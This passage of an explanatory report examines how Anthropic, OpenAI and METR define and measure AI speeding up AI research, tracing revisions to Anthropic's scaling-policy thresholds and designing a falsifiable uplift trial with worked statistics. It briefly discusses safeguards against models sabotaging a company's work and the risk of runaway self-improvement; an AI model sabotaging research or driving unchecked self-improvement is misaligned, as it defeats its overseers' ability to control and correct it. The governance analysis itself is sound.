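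Anthropic also tried to measure the pace of progress directly, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two groups. Most of that range is above the doubling in the policy. But the result depends heavily on one new model, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure that model well.

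Anthropic gave further reasons why the change did not meet the threshold. It interviewed the people who made the advances, and they said AI had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but it keeps the details secret, so only the outside reviewers who received more of them can check it. The company also argues that any help from AI came from earlier models, so the steeper line is not evidence of what Mythos Preview will contribute. Redwood Research disagrees, arguing that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

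### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. The same revision stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and instead required Anthropic to argue that each model was far enough below it. Its reasons were that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed often. The fact that models saturated the research suite supports this change, since a model can evidently pass such tests without being able to replace a researcher. But outsiders can check a test score much more easily than an argument based partly on private evidence.

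Later versions changed what a model would have to do:

| Policy version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level AI research; a separate threshold covered dramatic acceleration |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Being able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling it |
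| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of them at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubling of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

The change in February 2026 looks like a much higher bar, because a model could replace many junior researchers long before it doubled the pace of progress. But the policy became stricter about sabotage. If a model had crossed the old entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it was preventing the model from sabotaging its work. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for this purpose, which covers models with wide access to sensitive systems, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview and several earlier models already meet it.

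Anthropic was also unhappy with the old test, and said two weeks before the rewrite that ruling out the entry-level threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The new threshold did not solve this problem, as Anthropic still relied on one officer's judgement in April. It also removed the criterion outsiders could most easily picture, since most people understand a junior researcher's job better than a doubled rate of progress.

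Version 3.0 also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument would apply whether or not anyone could measure the threshold precisely. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

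Version 3.1 followed on 2 April. According to Anthropic, readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The company said it had always meant capabilities, which is the more natural reading because the original text uses the phrase "AI progress". The example of the waiting ideas shows why the two readings differ.

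The timing was still unfortunate. Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic published the fourfold estimate five days after the clarification. That estimate would have put the model over the threshold under the reading Anthropic had just ruled out. A fair revision should be made before anyone tests the next system, but Anthropic made this one during testing.

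Version 3.4 defines the doubling more exactly. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times as effective each year, doubled progress means making it 81 times as effective in one year, the gain that two ordinary years would bring (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI.

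The July revision also settled a harder case, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose AI systems used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 because the easy ideas have run out, but with AI's help they still improve by 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress has not accelerated. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady.

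That reason is coherent, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's April statement that it cared about the model's own contribution to progress, not the overall pace. Anthropic had also argued that if overall progress was not speeding up, AI was probably not speeding it up either, and the July example shows how that inference can fail. A company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress. If the slowdown then ended, for example because the company bought many more chips, progress could speed up suddenly and with little warning. The policy's other route would still cover a model able to replace the whole research staff.

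Anthropic publishes the old versions and a list of changes, so anyone can compare the wordings. But the April and July revisions both ruled out interpretations of the threshold that its current models were more likely to meet. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The August 2026 report and later models

On 14 August, five weeks after the latest revision, Anthropic published its next Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had rewritten two of its thresholds and now considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The report also covers a stronger internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before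 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

The report introduced a replacement for them, CoBench. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) as a set of problems that arose at Anthropic and that people there had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. Mythos Preview found 54.8% of the causes, Mythos 5 found 50.3% and Model 2 found 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

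A stated threshold of 85% is an improvement on an officer's impression, because a model either reaches it or doesn't. But CoBench leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular, so part of Model 2's lead may come from how the problems were selected. Finding the cause of a known problem is also only one part of a researcher's job. If a model reached 85% and still couldn't plan a project, Anthropic would have good reason to change the threshold, though critics could reasonably be suspicious of the change.

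Mowshowitz finds the new wording of the threshold for AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He objects to the habit of rewriting thresholds. They were originally meant as if-then commitments, in which a company says beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. He now expects Anthropic to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. He thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when it seems not to matter, because people in a hurry to release a model can easily persuade themselves that it doesn't.

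Anthropic in effect replies that the policy is a living document and that its knowledge of the risks is still changing. Both positions have some merit. As Mowshowitz himself says, a company that could never loosen a rule would be reluctant to make strict ones. But he also reports that a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers now think AI could replace junior employees within several months. That alone might have forced a decision under the wording that applied until February.

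In its system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again judges the risk from automated AI research to be low, because the model remains well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers and speeds up internal research in line with current trends. Anthropic adds that METR's testing was consistent with this.

### OpenAI's threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it improves on how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. The "Critical" level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

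OpenAI's "High" level is based on how much AI helps researchers, whereas Anthropic's old threshold was based on whether AI could do a junior researcher's whole job. A model could therefore reach "High" without being able to replace anyone, by writing code quickly and well for people who check it. OpenAI would then have to respond when Anthropic's current policy might not require anything. At the upper end, Anthropic's policy would apply first, because its threshold is progress twice as fast, while OpenAI's "Critical" level requires progress five times as fast.

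If Anthropic's fourfold gain were accurate and meant that AI was worth as much as quadrupling the staff, each researcher would have the equivalent of three extra colleagues. That would probably be enough for OpenAI's "High" level, but by Anthropic's own estimate it would fall well short of doubling progress. OpenAI would still face the same difficulty in measuring the gain, because someone would have to work out how much a mid-career engineer is worth to a researcher and whether the AI system is worth as much.

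## Designing a usefulness test that can be failed

Suppose a company tells a biology institute that its AI system will speed up data analysis. The institute could buy the system, ask its scientists a year later whether they like it, and still not know whether the claim was true. To get a definite answer, the company and the institute have to agree before a trial on what result would count as failure.

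### A trial in a biology institute

Suppose 20 biologists at the institute each analyse about one set of gene-activity data a week. The plan for a trial might look like this:

| What to fix in advance | The institute's choice |
|---|---|
| Experts | The 20 biologists who do these analyses |
| Tasks | Analyses that a computer draws at random from the institute's own queue |
| Comparison | The usual software and internet searches, but no generative AI |
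| Assignment | A coin flip for each task, after the biologist has estimated how long it will take |
| Outcome | Hours the biologist works on the analysis, including corrections |
| Pass mark | The system passes if it saves more than 14% of the time and fails if it saves less than 6% |
| Limit on errors | To pass, the system must not raise the rate of serious errors by 8 percentage points or more |
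| Assessors | Two outside specialists who look for errors without knowing which analyses involved AI |
| End date | 30 June 2027 |
| Adjudicator | A statistician who works for neither the company nor the institute |

A computer draws the tasks so that nobody can hold back those the system would do well or badly on. But the tasks cover only data analysis. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. A pass would therefore show that the system helps with data analysis at this institute, not that it helps with research in general.

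Comparing the system with no AI at all measures its whole benefit, but "no AI" is hard to define. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them pointed out that programmers already had automatic code completion before AI assistants arrived. Search engines sometimes use AI too, so the researchers have to specify in the plan which ones the biologists may use. In its biological risk evaluations, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as ordinary software improves.

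An institute that already has an AI system could compare the new one with it. This would show how much better the new system is, but not how much either one helps. A third option is to compare the system with a human colleague, which tests whether it could replace one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The models clearly failed that test, but a model that falls short of the standard might still save employees a lot of time.

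The biologists will always know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may affect how they work. The institute can at least avoid telling assessors which results were produced with AI. It should also avoid assessors who have published on the same question, since scientists tend to prefer ideas that resemble their own.

The plan must also specify the exact calculation. In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about twice the previous pace, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The same evidence could therefore put Anthropic above or below a threshold of double the previous pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment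 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The institute's adjudicator should have a written right to publish the whole calculation.

### How many tasks the trial needs

Some analyses take an hour and others take days, so statisticians compare the logarithms of the times. If log time has a standard deviation of 0.8, a typical task takes about 2.2 times as long as the middle one, or is shorter by the same factor. A 20% cut in time lowers the logarithm by 0.223, because ln 0.8 = −0.223. The number of tasks needed in each arm, with AI and without, is

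n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / 0.223² ≈ 202.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real 20% cut. The two arms need 404 analyses in total, which would take the 20 biologists about 20 weeks. If the system halved the time, 21 analyses per arm would be enough, but detecting a 10% cut would take about 900 per arm.

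If an ordinary significance test shows no significant saving, the company can say that the trial was too small. The institute therefore needs a separate rule for failure. With 202 tasks per arm, a measured saving of 20% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 32%. The system passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if the whole interval is below 20%. These conditions give the plan's pass mark of 14% and fail mark of 6%, and a measured saving between them is inconclusive.

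Under this rule, a system that really saves 20% has an 80% chance of passing on speed and a 2.5% chance of failing. For a system that saves nothing, these chances are reversed. The company can't blame a failure on the size of the trial, because it accepted these odds before the trial began.

The formula assumes that task times are independent, but one biologist's times tend to be similar because some people are consistently quicker than others. Flipping a coin to decide whether each task is done with AI removes much of this problem, since each biologist then works both with and without it. If the institute instead assigned each biologist to only one arm, it would need more tasks. With 20 tasks per person, and a tenth of the variation in log time coming from differences between people, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the trial would need about 60 biologists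 instead of 20.

The biologists' own time estimates can shorten the trial. If the logarithms of the estimated and actual times have a correlation of 0.6, the estimates account for 36% of the variation, and about 130 tasks per arm are enough. That would save around seven weeks.

### METR's developer trials

METR ran a trial of this kind with software developers in 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

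Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between estimated and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI was helping.

Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for the AI to contribute. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects. The 95% interval for the extra time was wide, from 2% to 39%, and the tools were from early 2025. The study is still strong evidence that experienced people can think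 a tool is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after being used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

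Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose there are 100 ten-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. If developers hold back those 30, the trial would measure a saving of 5%, although AI would save 21.5% across all 100 tasks.

One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

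METR's newest design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for training a language model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

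Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. But the 1.8 figure compares two AI models and doesn't show what either adds to a person working alone. A single task may also favour one model. Making a program run faster has a clear score and allows quick experiments, so the advantage could be much smaller on a vague problem.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Trials without AI are also becoming more expensive, since tasks take people longer without it. A survey is much cheaper. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including researchers and engineers, how AI had changed their work in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Part of the difference may come from minor jobs, such as building an elaborate dashboard that a project hardly needs.

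The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The groups and measures differ, so the two results could both be right, but those developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, which is a reason to treat the respondents' estimate with caution. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI.

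Sample size matters too, even when every answer is the same. Suppose 16 randomly chosen people all say "no" when asked whether an AI system could do a colleague's job. If the true share who would say "yes" is p, the chance of getting no "yes" is (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 5% when p is about 17%. So we can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that one person in six would say "yes". Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 people all saying "no", and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

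METR criticised Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 for its small sample and its wording. The 16 employees surveyed were also not a random sample of AI researchers, so even the 17% bound doesn't apply to researchers elsewhere. They worked for the company that made the model, and they may have known how their answers would affect its release. Surveying more of the same staff would reduce the effect of chance but not these biases.

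A survey measures only what people believe, even if its sample is perfectly random. Liao and colleagues found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, a group that would include few people who had tried AI and given up on it.

### Trials with scientists

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial testing whether Claude Mythos Preview could help people make biological weapons, but it also shows how a scientific trial can have a definite pass mark. Biologists with PhD-level training and no weapons expertise had 16 hours with the model to write a complete protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

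Anthropic would have considered it notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The twelve who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, more than twice that threshold, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group still did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet.

But the pass mark applies to the quality of the protocols, not to how much the model improved them. If the control group had averaged 1.9 failures and the Mythos Preview group 1.7, the model would have met the mark while adding almost nothing. A test of uplift needs a pass mark for the difference between the groups. It also needs more people. With a standard deviation of 2 failures, groups of six and twelve could reliably detect only a difference of about three failures or more.

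Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, with additional tools. These averaged 4.0 failures, so there is no sign that involving a biologist improved the protocols, though five attempts are too few to conclude more than that. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave difficult laboratory work to do.

Each trial needs its own control group, as the results for older models show. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures in an earlier trial, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by people using its successor, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group was made up of different people, who could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either difference might explain the gap, and so might chance.

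EAIRA, the evaluation method from Argonne National Laboratory, takes almost the opposite approach, because the scientists bring their own problems. In what Cappello and colleagues call lab-style experiments, researchers work through a problem, such as solving a differential equation, with a model and analyse its responses in detail. In field-style experiments, more than 100 researchers tried models on problems from their own fields. Software then summarised their assessments to show where the models were strong or weak.

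These problems are more realistic than a single fixed protocol, and nobody needs to know the answers in advance. But the researchers volunteered, and the method collects their opinions of the models without measuring what they would have achieved alone, so it can't measure uplift. The biology institute could use such sessions before its trial to find out which analyses its scientists would give to an AI system, and then use the randomized trial to judge whether the system is useful.

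### When the model changes or the rules break down

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may change while it is being tested. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still planning its study, although the model's name had not changed. If such a change reaches all participants at once, the trial still measures the effect of a system that changed partway through. But if it reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same arm are using different systems.

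According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July 2026. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. Developers who had to return to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, got new code accepted into their projects at almost the same rate as before.

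That seems to conflict with METR's 1.8x speed-up, but METR compared Fable 5 with an older model, Opus 4.6, and measured progress on one task. Getting code accepted also depends on how quickly colleagues review it, and an interruption of less than three weeks may be too short to affect that.

The biology institute should ask the company to keep one version of the model available until the end date, and the verdict should name that version. The plan should also specify what happens if the model becomes unavailable before then. The adjudicator could, for example, analyse only the finished tasks and widen the inconclusive range to account for the smaller number of tasks.

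Participants may also use AI when they have been told not to. METR found only 3 cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings from its first trial, but that was before developers became so reluctant to work without AI. If the biologists secretly used AI in a quarter of the tasks meant to be done without it, a true saving of 20% would look like about 15%, and the institute would need about 360 tasks per arm instead of 202 to detect it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest monitoring, restricted laptops, and an amnesty at the end in which participants can admit without penalty that they used AI.

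The adjudicator should also count every assigned task, including unfinished ones. If biologists abandon the hardest analyses when they can't use AI, the ones they complete will be easier than average, and working without AI will look faster than it is.

### When speed hides errors

The Next Web describes a common worry that AI-written code arrives sooner but its bugs turn up later. Data analysis has the same problem. A biologist who tests the wrong set of genes may finish the analysis early and discover the mistake only after months of experiments.

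Suppose an analysis takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it, and a serious error takes 25 hours to fix. If 10% of analyses contain such an error without AI and 20% with it, the average total time is 12.5 hours without AI and 13 hours with it. An increase of 8 percentage points in the error rate is enough to cancel the 2 hours saved, so the plan sets its limit there.

With 202 tasks per arm, a system that adds no errors has about a 76% chance of showing that it stays within this limit. It also has an 80% chance of passing on speed if it is a good system, so its chance of passing the whole trial is only about 61% if the two results are independent. Most of the other outcomes would be inconclusive, and the institute could make these less likely by running the trial for longer. Ruling out a rise of 3 points would take about 1,570 tasks per arm.

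Assessors can also miss errors. The institute could mix in some datasets with planted effects, where the correct findings are known. If the assessors often fail to notice that an analysis missed a planted effect, their error counts for the real data are probably too low.

### Forecasts and bets

Before the trial starts, people who disagree about the AI system can bet on the result or publish forecasts. Either way, they need a written rule for deciding who was right, which a question like "Will AI transform biology?" lacks. They could instead ask "Will the adjudicator announce by 31 July 2027 that the system passed under the January plan?" and specify what happens if the trial stops early. Herbert Simon's ten-year prediction about computer chess was clear enough that anyone could see by 1967 that it had failed.

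A bet shows only that each side liked the odds. With a forecasting question, organisers can ask many people for a probability or a number and then measure how wrong each of them was. Only the trial can show whether the AI system is useful, but bets and forecasts make it harder for people to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

METR's first developer trial settled one such question. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict its result. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the developers' time by 39% and the machine-learning experts by 38%. AI increased it by 19%. Nobody could reasonably say the slowdown had been obvious, because both groups had, on average, predicted a large speedup.

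The experts also had money at stake. Most could earn up to $50, according to the rule

payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (result − forecast)²)).

The experts forecast the ratio of time without AI to time with AI. A 19% slowdown gives a result of 0.84, while a 39% cut in time means a forecast of 1.64. An expert who forecast 1.64 would have received about $18.

Even this rule had weaknesses, which matter more when the sums are larger. Because nobody can lose money, an exaggerated forecast may pay better than an honest average. Someone who thinks the result is equally likely to be 1 or 4 would earn nothing by forecasting 2.5, which is too far from both, but would earn $25 on average by forecasting 1. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and say they chose the rule for simplicity.

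The payment also depends on how the slowdown is calculated. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and correcting for this gave 19%. With the raw figure, the forecast of a 39% cut would have paid about $10. Two people who had bet on whether the slowdown would exceed 25% could both have claimed to have won, unless they had agreed on the calculation beforehand.

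### Changing the criterion after a pass

Suppose the AI system passes the institute's trial. A year later, the director notices that the biologists are publishing no faster, because they still wait weeks for the sequencing machine. The director could reasonably design the next trial to test whether AI shortens whole projects, but it would be unfair to conclude that the first system had never passed.

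Anthropic faced a similar choice with one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers models that can "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons of extreme destructiveness. In April 2026 it acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of this threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general. Anthropic said this wasn't the danger it had in mind and it would probably revise the wording. The new wording may well be better, but it should stay on record that the models met a literal reading of the old one.

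To keep revisions fair, the institute can require the adjudicator to judge each system by the criterion in force when its trial began, leave that verdict on the public record and apply any new criterion only to later trials. It can also require the next trial to include the old system where possible, so readers can tell whether a lower success rate comes from weaker systems or a harder test.

Mistakes in the data need separate treatment. If the institute finds that it recorded some hours in the wrong arm, the adjudicator should correct them and recalculate the result, whichever side benefits. The institute would then publish the original verdict, the correction and the new verdict together. The search for mistakes has to be as thorough after a pass as after a failure. If the director only wants a harder test, the first system stays recorded as having passed the January 2027 criterion for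 data analysis.
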